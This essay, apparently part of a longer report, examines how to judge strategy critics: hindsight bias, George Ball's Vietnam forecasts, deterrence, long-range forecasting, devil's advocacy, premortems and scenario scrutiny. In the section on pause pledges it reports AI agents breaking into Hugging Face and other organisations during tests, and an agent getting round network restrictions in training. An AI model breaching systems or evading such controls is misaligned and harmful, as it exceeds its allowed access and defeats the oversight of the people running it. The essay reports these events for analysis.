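People who grade a critic usually know how the plan turned out, and this makes them worse judges of what anyone could have known beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested this effect on students in Israel. They read 150-word accounts of events they probably didn't know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each also read that a different outcome had happened,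 which was false for three of them. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% among students who didn't know the outcome and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who didn't know the outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

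The outcome students were told also changed which facts they thought relevant. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who weren't told the outcome rated this fact 4.28, those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11, and those told that the British won rated it 5.78.

Fischhoff next gave students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, then tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving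 it a higher probability than they had. A critic's memory of an old warning, such as Landau-Taylor's of 2013, is therefore weaker evidence than a document written at the time.

Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. One in 2021, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, found no reliable effect. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes, so the bias is probably real. But Fischhoff's figures may not be a good guide to its size.

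Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems to have been. Baron and Hershey tested for a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to +3 for clearly correct. In one pair of cases, a physician chose a bypass operation with an 8% death rate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

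Across all the matched pairs, decisions with good results scored 0.70 higher. Many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found a larger effect when they ran the experiment with 692 people and compared the ratings of different participants. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

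These participants rated decision-makers, not critics. But if a patient's death makes the surgeon seem careless, a plan's failure will probably make the planner seem foolish and the critic wise, regardless of what either had reason to believe beforehand.

### George Ball and the war in Vietnam

Few strategy critiques have received as clear a verdict as George Ball's. Ball was under secretary of state to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In September 1964, Johnson made him a strategy red-teamer by asking him to act as critic of the advisers who wanted stronger military action in Vietnam (White, 2007, *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*).

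By 5 October, Ball had written a 67-page memorandum on the assumptions behind American policy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists its four options as continuing the present course, taking over the war, bombing the North and working for a political settlement. Ball favoured a settlement. He expected bombing to leave the Saigon government as weak as before and to provoke North Vietnam into sending its own troops south, which would force Johnson to send American troops to save Saigon.

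Ball's colleagues rejected the paper, and he didn't give it to Johnson during the election campaign. It reached the president only in late February 1965, after he had approved sustained bombing. Johnson called a meeting to discuss it, where the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that Ball had greatly exaggerated the difficulties.

*A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1 July 1965) warned that no one had shown that a white ground force of any size could win a guerrilla war in the jungle among people who refused to help it. Ball argued that once casualties were heavy, the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation, and he thought humiliation was more likely than achieving them. Johnson went to war that month. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnamese forces captured Saigon in April 1975, ten and a half years after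 Ball's first long memorandum on the war.

Officials had received a similar warning from war games. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series called SIGMA, in which officers and officials played the governments involved. The first game of 1964 had three teams of about 15 players, and its umpires could decide the results by their own judgement, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The game's director, quoted in War on the Rocks, thought North Vietnam could probably withstand whatever air and commando raids South Vietnam could carry out, and keep up its pressure on the South. The national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part in the series, yet the Hoover Institution finds little evidence that it influenced policy. A later game ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, and Johnson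 announced a large troop increase on 28 July, before it ended.

A war game can produce a result in a week, but umpires decide that result, and officials who disagreed with Ball could disagree with the umpires too. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting when the bombing would start and the dates when the Marines would land at Da Nang. Someone who already knew how the war went picked out those successes, so they are weak evidence without a count of the games' other predictions.

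Ball's own forecasts are easier to count, because he wrote most of them down.

| Date | Ball's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | If Kennedy sends combat troops, 300,000 Americans will be there within five years | Kennedy sent advisers instead. After Johnson sent combat troops, the total reached about 385,000 by the end of 1966 |
| October 1964 | Bombing will bring northern troops into the South, then American ones | Both came in 1965, but the first northern regulars had set out before the bombing began |
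| July 1965 | A large American force will more likely end in humiliation than success | The United States withdrew in 1973 and Saigon fell in 1975 |
| January 1966 | Sustained bombing will probably lead to war with China in six to nine months | Johnson resumed the bombing, and there was no such war |

Ball made the forecast about China in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, which he wrote during a pause in the bombing. He argued that the bombers would be drawn to more and more sensitive targets until they crossed a threshold, and that nobody would know where it was until after the catastrophe. Johnson read the memorandum and continued to restrict bombing near the Chinese border, partly for fear of China. Warnings like Ball's may have made Johnson more careful and so helped prevent the war Ball predicted, or China may never have intended to fight, in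 which case Ball was wrong. The absence of a war fits both explanations, as the quiet new year of 2000 did.

White also shows that Ball was an inconsistent critic. In August 1963 he pressed for a coup against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, which deepened the American commitment. A year later he helped draft the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which gave Johnson authority to use force. He raised no objection at two crucial meetings on bombing in February 1965, and that June he told Johnson he could accept more troops for a trial period. Ball's grade would depend on which of these positions the grader counted.

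Johnson's escalation of the war didn't achieve its purpose, and the officials who had called Ball's objections exaggerated were mistaken. But we can't tell whether Ball's alternative, a negotiated compromise, would have worked, because no one tried it in 1965. Ball argued that Washington overestimated how much a compromise would damage American credibility, and he may have been right.

Ball's reputation rests on his successes. Time's *Pentagon Papers*, written when the secret documents became public in 1971, calls him prescient, and a modern introduction to the July memorandum calls his warning prophetic. His forecast of war with China is much less famous. Correct advice can also be forgotten. The National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* mentions that in November 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state with a reputation as a hawk, wrote a secret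 memorandum leaning towards withdrawal, which his superiors suppressed.

Critics who predict disasters that never happen are usually forgotten, so the famous critics are a misleading sample. If 64 people guessed at random whether each of six plans would fail, on average one of them would get all six right, and historians would probably credit that person with foresight.

### Deterrence, where success looks like nothing

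Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, so its success is harder to observe than an event like the fall of Saigon. To count a crisis that ended without an attack as a success for deterrence, a historian has to show that one side seriously considered attacking, that the other side made a threat, and that the threat was the reason for holding back. The leaders' own accounts may not settle this, because those who backed down have good reason to deny that they ever meant to attack, and those who made threats have good reason to claim the credit.

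To measure deterrence, the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state had tried to protect another state from attack by threatening force, some with nuclear weapons and many without. Their paper, *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), coded more than half as successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and rejected most of them. In many, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack or that the supposed defender had been trying to deter anyone. Huth and Russett defended their coding in the same journal later that year.

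Collecting 54 cases would solve the problem of the single trial and give more than the 37 verdicts needed to grade a critic, if people could agree on the verdict in each. These scholars couldn't even agree on which crises were tests of deterrence. Archives can help because they sometimes reveal what a government intended, but they may open decades late, and officials also write misleading memoranda.

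Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers is a single case. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. Supporters of deterrence treat this as a success, while some critics think the world has been lucky. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be 0.99^77, or about 46%, so a critic who believed in that risk has little reason to change their mind. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to failed attacks on a model, 77 years without nuclear war can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 4% a year. Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, or that it was 98.6%, because the only estimate ruled out by the absence of war is 100%.

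### Promises to pause

AI companies have provided a much quicker test. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with what the models could do, and other companies later made similar commitments. Critics objected that a company would break a voluntary promise as soon as keeping it meant falling behind a competitor.

The verdict seemed to come after 29 months. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and, under its new policy, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The news site Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*.

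In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI added that it had held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got round its network restrictions during training, according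 to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Whether the critics were right depends on what they meant. If they meant that a written promise wouldn't survive competition, Anthropic's change of policy confirmed it, at least for Anthropic. If they meant that no company would stop training while its rivals were racing, the pauses are some evidence against them, but the companies chose the timing and scope themselves, and the pauses that had ended by early September had lasted only weeks. A critic can add that the companies stopped only after their systems had broken into other people's computers, whereas the original promise was to stop before a model became too dangerous. A defender can answer that years of planning for a pause made it easier to carry one out. We can't tell which of them is right because we can't observe what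 would have happened in 2026 without the pledge.

One pause looks closer to what the pledge promised. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model had reached the highest level of danger in its safety policy, and that it had paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. But this too came less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how either company would treat a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

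## Whether critics improve without prompt feedback

Most people get better at their work partly by finding out when they are wrong. Strategy critics often don't find out, so a long career may make them better judges of plans or only more confident ones. Psychologists have studied when experience produces skill, and have tested ways of criticising plans that don't require waiting to see how the plans turn out.

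### How experience turns into skill

Daniel Kahneman studied how people's intuitions mislead them, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions are excellent, such as fire commanders. The two psychologists spent several years working through their differences and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled judgement. The situation must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

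Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but they have no reliable cues to learn because share prices already reflect what the public knows. Luck doesn't prevent learning if the odds are stable, so a good poker player loses many hands and still gets better at recognising a favourable bet.

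A feeling of certainty is a poor sign of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how sure an expert sounds, and to ask how predictable the field is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

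The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises a kind environment as one that gives accurate and reliable feedback, as the weather does to a meteorologist, and a wicked one as one where feedback is absent or biased. Hogarth's best-known example is an early 20th-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands, so he gave his patients the disease he had predicted. Because the feedback was quick and looked clear, he learned to trust a worthless intuition.

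### Attackers and critics

Language models behave consistently enough for attackers to learn from them. A model may answer the same email differently each time, but, as in poker, the odds of each kind of answer stay roughly the same until the developer changes something. Some attacks still work after the change, as the old DeepSeek jailbreak did.

Some of what a strategy critic studies is regular too. Chinese local officials whose careers depend on growth have hidden bad figures from Beijing, and someone who has followed several such cases has had a chance to learn the signs. But nobody has had the same chance to learn how countries decide whether to abandon a treaty on superintelligence.

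Attackers also get far more practice than critics. An entrant in Gray Swan's contest could collect dozens of verdicts in an afternoon, more than a strategy critic will probably get in a career.

Fast verdicts can still be wrong. The entrant who got credit for making an agent repeat "week-end" 100 times learned how to satisfy the judge, which doesn't help anyone make the agent safer. An attacker who practised all year against a judge as unreliable as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* might become very good at eliciting text that only looks dangerous. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, concludes that engineers must build kind systems, which for red-teaming means checking the judge as well as the model.

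Strategy critics get quick feedback too, but it comes from readers, such as the reviewers of the ControlAI sprint. After many reviews, a critic will know which objections reviewers like, but these may not be the ones that come true. A critic can also cause the outcome they predict, as the typhoid physician did. If an influential critic says that no government will join a treaty, governments may become less willing to join, and the treaty's failure will seem to prove the critic right.

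Kahneman and Klein also warn that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Intelligence analysts may grow confident from ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Someone who has broken dozens of AI models has good reason to trust their sense of how the next one will fail, but that experience is no reason to trust their sense of which AI law will fail.

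### Forecasts over decades

Many objections to a strategy are forecasts, so records of long-range forecasting are the closest evidence on whether critics can be right without prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein concluded from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported on years of forecasts by political experts, that highly educated specialists had predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They thought the task was impossible. They argued that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can know how.

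Tetlock thinks readers have exaggerated his results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that his book mainly covered forecasts of one to five years. The book found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that accuracy fell as the events became more distant. But it had no data on whether anyone can forecast further ahead.

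They could test this in 2022, when some of the project's old forecasts came due. Thirteen people had estimated in 1988 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and estimated the chances of 40 secessions and border changes. The researchers scored each estimate by the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

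| Topic | Average score of specialists | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Secessions and border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Over 10 and 25 years, they easily beat a rule that always predicted no change, and they also beat one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On secessions and borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear questions.

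This is thin evidence against the view that long-range political forecasting is impossible. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. The forecasters worked quickly, and their scale jumped from 0 to 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, of the countries on the list, became declared nuclear powers. The researchers counted each country and period separately, which gave 126 nuclear questions. The answer to 10 of them was yes, and five of those were about Pakistan. The specialists' lead may therefore depend on having been right about a few countries. Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores for hypothetical outcomes. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, and it would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

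The specialists can't have learned to make 25-year forecasts from feedback on earlier ones. They presumably relied on what they knew about weapons programmes and the governments that ran them. So a critic may be able to judge questions about the distant future well by knowing a lot about what drives the outcome, even without feedback on similar questions. But the specialists on secession also knew their subject and it didn't help them, and in 1997 it would have been hard to tell which group to trust.

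Better evidence is scarce, partly because old forecasts are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score, and that the information needed to check others is secret, unreliable or lost. Some forecasts were precise, such as a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But population is easier to forecast and check than the collapse of a treaty, because it changes slowly and governments count it, while a treaty can collapse suddenly and its members may try to hide it.

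### What training and practice add

Forecasters of nearer events do improve. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Its volunteers forecast political and economic events, most of which would be settled within months. Those who received less than an hour of training in reasoning about probability scored 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers. Practice also helped. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters also benefited from working in teams and spent more time updating their forecasts.

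Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had participants answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and say how sure they were of each answer. After each session, they showed participants how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, probably because people learned to shift their numbers, for example by saying 75% where they would once have said 90%. The improvement carried over modestly to several similar tasks, but not at all to two others.

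A strategy critic could train in the same way, by forecasting events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a country will pass an AI law. That would probably reduce the critic's overconfidence somewhat, but it might not help them notice which part of a plan will fail in 2040. Argument doesn't seem to be a good substitute for feedback either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

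### Real dissent and assigned dissent

If critics can't learn from outcomes, an organisation can still try to make them criticise better. One old method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the plan whatever they really think. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk concluded that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. Some experiments in this line of research measured accuracy by having people make predictions that the researchers could check, while others relied on ratings. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on higher-quality assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but they took longer.

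The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that dissent can be assigned. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three people who argued from a script. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some sessions the third argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same words in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held.

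*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion matched the assigned one, contradicted it or was unknown to the group. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates, including the one who believed the assigned argument. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. George Ball may have had a similar problem. He believed what he wrote about Vietnam, but President Johnson had asked him to act as the critic, which made it easier for his colleagues to treat his warnings as part of the job.

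Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they can't show whether the dissenters were right. She argues that even a mistaken dissenter frees other people to question the majority. That is useful to a group still choosing a plan, but it doesn't help a planner decide which objections to believe.

Psychologists have also tested whether dissent helps groups find a right answer. They asked 135 groups of three people to choose between four job candidates and divided the facts so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start succeeded significantly more often, even when no member had favoured the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. The members of each group had all the facts between them, whereas a group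 discussing a treaty may lack the decisive facts however well it argues, because they concern what governments will do years later.

### The premortem

In a premortem, team members hear the plan, imagine it has failed disastrously, and spend a couple of minutes writing down reasons why. They then take turns reading these aloud. Klein devised the method so that people could safely voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves out of politeness or fear.

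Supporters of the premortem often rely on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the extra ones could have been wrong or trivial. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". His later paper with Kahneman accurately describes it as an increase in the number of criticisms.

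Later experiments measured other things.

| Researchers | Participants | Task | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) | 178 students | Assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu | Confidence in the plan |
| Gallop and Bischoff (2016) | 101 programme managers and engineers, in teams | Find the risks in giving a torpedo a new kind of fuse | Experts' ratings of the risks, and matches with what went wrong in the real case |
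| Keysor and colleagues (2020) | 53 students, then 43 others | Assess a university's response to a security breach | Confidence in the plan and claimed understanding of it |
| Gandhi (2021) | 937, 708 and 615 people, in three studies | Predict sports results, or pursue a health goal | Confidence, explanations of the result, and action to improve it |

The students in the 2010 experiment lost about twice as much confidence after a premortem as after listing either the plan's drawbacks alone or both its advantages and drawbacks. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that a premortem reduced confidence, and that groups and individuals didn't differ significantly. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and a premortem on an excellent plan would presumably reduce confidence too. Gandhi's much larger studies found less overconfidence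 after a premortem, especially compared with people who had imagined success. But the premortem also made people more inclined to explain their results in a self-serving way, and they did no more than the others to improve those results.

The torpedo experiment came closest to testing whether the objections were right. The researchers based the task on a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so they could check whether each team found them. Teams that did a premortem were more likely to find these risks than teams that brainstormed in the usual way, and the experts rated more of the premortem teams' other risks as both creative and plausible. This result should encourage strategy red-teamers the most, although it comes from a single engineering case with experienced engineers.

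In a field test, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed exercises, half with a premortem and half with the usual military procedure. They committed fewer fouls after a premortem and took no longer. This shows better performance, but the test covered only tasks that ended soon after the planning.

Organisations that use premortems could learn more from them than laboratories can, if they kept records and compared the predicted failures with the real ones. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It judged the method a much more efficient way to identify risks, but the risks a team lists still need to be checked against what later happened.

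Governments have a reason to avoid keeping such records. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have used premortems on national security strategy. They fear that the results would leak and weaken support for the strategy, so they worked with a small trusted group and wrote nothing down. That probably made the participants more candid, but it also means that nobody can check later which of them foresaw what went wrong.

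### Structured techniques in intelligence work

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, American intelligence agencies taught their analysts procedures called structured analytic techniques. Some of them, including devil's advocacy and a "red team" exercise in which analysts try to think like an adversary, are forms of strategy red-teaming. The agencies hoped the procedures would make up for the slow and ambiguous feedback analysts get from events.

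*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND Corporation, 2016) found that the agencies didn't systematically check whether the techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the others. As with the extra reasons in the 1989 experiment, the broader range doesn't show whether the reports were more accurate.

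Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami did measure accuracy, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They trained half of a group of 50 intelligence analysts in the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which the analyst lists the possible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. All the analysts then estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of several fictional tribes, a problem for which probability theory gives the right answers. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts who used no particular method.

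The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, as the probabilities of competing explanations should, and then averaged the results across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. The analysts received no further training or feedback, so the gain came entirely from how the researchers combined their judgements. But averaging, like Apart Research's correction for biased reviewers, can't remove an error that everyone shares.

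## What in a strategy critique can be checked at once

A critique of a plan contains separate claims, and a planner can check some of them the same day. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree on what the project calls Plan A and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a formal treaty would need the US Senate's consent, that core work on the inspection system hasn't started or is behind schedule, and that terms generous enough for Beijing would be unacceptable in Washington. Anyone can check the first objection against the US Constitution and the second against the project's own review of the technology, but only a negotiation could test the third.

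A single objection can also combine a claim that can be checked at once with one that can't. The critic of Phase 0 predicted that Chinese local officials would protect a favoured laboratory, and cited the local governments in Hebei and Shandong that disabled pollution monitors. A reader can confirm what happened in Hebei. That makes the prediction more believable but doesn't test it, because a laboratory close to superintelligence might alarm Beijing far more than a polluting factory did.

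### Six kinds of claim

Most claims in a strategy critique fall into six kinds. The table gives a rough estimate of how long a competent person would need to check a claim of each kind.

| Kind of claim | How to check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact or arithmetic | Look up the source or redo the sum | Minutes or hours |
| Contradiction between parts of the plan | Read the whole plan closely | Hours or days |
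| Missing technology, law or authority | Ask engineers or lawyers | Days or weeks |
| Rule that people can obey to the letter and still defeat | Work out an example | Days or months |
| Prediction of how people will behave | Wait for events | Years, if ever |
| Judgement of value | No observation can settle it | Never |

If a plan holds the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance over a century is about 63%, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out. An attack with a 1% success rate has the same chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This calculation takes a minute to check. Some disputes about numbers take a little longer because the inputs are uncertain. Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a reader objected that a secret Chinese project might have chips equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100s, enough to simulate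 over a million human brains. A member of the team replied that this estimate didn't yet allow for detection. Anyone can look up how the AI Futures Project arrived at the 1.5 million, but the figure for a brain's computing power is a guess.

A critic who says a plan needs something that doesn't exist is usually making two claims. Engineers or lawyers can confirm that the thing is missing today. Whether it will still be missing when the plan needs it is a forecast, which the planners can prove wrong by building it. For example, critics of a treaty on AI often say that no country could verify another's compliance. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving which version of a model is running looked feasible with current methods. But the secure hardware that could help with this generally couldn't handle the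 largest models, and many other approaches weren't ready for use at scale.

A rule can also fail while everyone obeys it. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and money launderers used to avoid these reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, until Congress made the splitting a crime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this to splitting up a training run to stay below a reporting threshold, as the critic of Phase 0 thought a laboratory could. One example that complies with a rule's text but defeats its purpose is enough to prove this flaw, just as one transcript is enough to prove a flaw in a model.

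Judgements of value are easy to mistake for predictions. A critic who calls a 20-year delay unworkable may mean that governments would refuse it, or that it would do too much harm, for example by delaying some medicines 20 years. Two people could agree on every consequence of the delay and still disagree about whether it was worth it. It helps to ask the critic which they mean, since more research might change their mind about what governments would do but probably not about whether the harm is acceptable.

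### Scenario scrutiny

Abstract plans often hide the claims that a critic could check. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) introduces scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by writing out a plausible course of events in which it works. The planner supposes that a government adopts the policy, then describes step by step what the government, its rivals and the companies do until the policy has made the world better.

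At each step of the scenario, the planner asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits on what it can do. If the scenario has China keeping a treaty that it would gain by breaking, the planner must either change the treaty or explain why China complies.

A planner who can't write a plausible scenario has found a serious fault in the policy, but writing one only meets a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares the scenario to a blueprint that a builder submits when bidding for a contract. The blueprint isn't a sufficient reason to hire the builder, but a client would be unwise to hire one who couldn't produce it.

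Asking what happens next is a good way to expose vague plans. Many people want the United States to beat China to AI that matches people at all intellectual work. If it gets there a year ahead, it might sabotage China's programme, sell China access or wait while China catches up. These choices lead to very different futures, and someone writing a scenario has to pick one. Similarly, a government may plan to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. But if AI can also do the new jobs, the writer will struggle to say what the workers do next.

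The question about equilibrium tends to expose hopeful assumptions, such as that a treaty's members will never look for a way out. A scenario can also show that a policy doesn't address the main danger. In *AI 2027*, an American company must choose between running an AI it may not be able to control and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. A law making companies liable for harm wouldn't help much at that moment. Its supporters can reply that they designed it for other dangers, or as a small part of a larger programme. The project accepts this reply and considers scenario scrutiny most useful for grand plans.

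The project also found a problem in its own work. While writing the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines, and changed which policies they thought most urgent. The team found this flaw without waiting for a treaty, and engineers could confirm that the technology was missing.

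The result is harder to interpret when a plan survives. The project warns of "illusory confidence", in which writers become surer of their views because they have been concrete, while still being confused about parts of the story they skipped. It also notes that people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them, so someone who spends months describing a future may come to expect it. This concern is worth taking seriously because Gandhi found that people were more overconfident after imagining success than after a premortem, and scenario scrutiny involves imagining success in great detail. The project recommends outside reviewers and several different scenarios.

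The number of possible scenarios grows very quickly as uncertain features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as how fast it develops and who leads, with 47 possible values in total. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. At an hour each, one person would need more than 7,000 working years to test a plan against them all. The researchers asked experts for forecasts and used a computer to reduce the list to four, but those four are a good guide only if the forecasts are accurate.

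The question about equilibrium also depends on the planner's view of what each actor wants. One reader commented that President Trump often acts on ego or whim, so a test that assumes governments pursue their interests would mislead planners. The project's answer is that scenarios can include leaders who act against their interests if the writer explains why. Readers can then see the assumption, though they still can't check it.

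### What a tabletop exercise adds

In a written scenario, the planner decides how opponents respond, whereas in a tabletop exercise other people play the governments and companies, and sometimes the AI, while a facilitator rules on what happens. Players who want to win may find responses that the planner overlooked.

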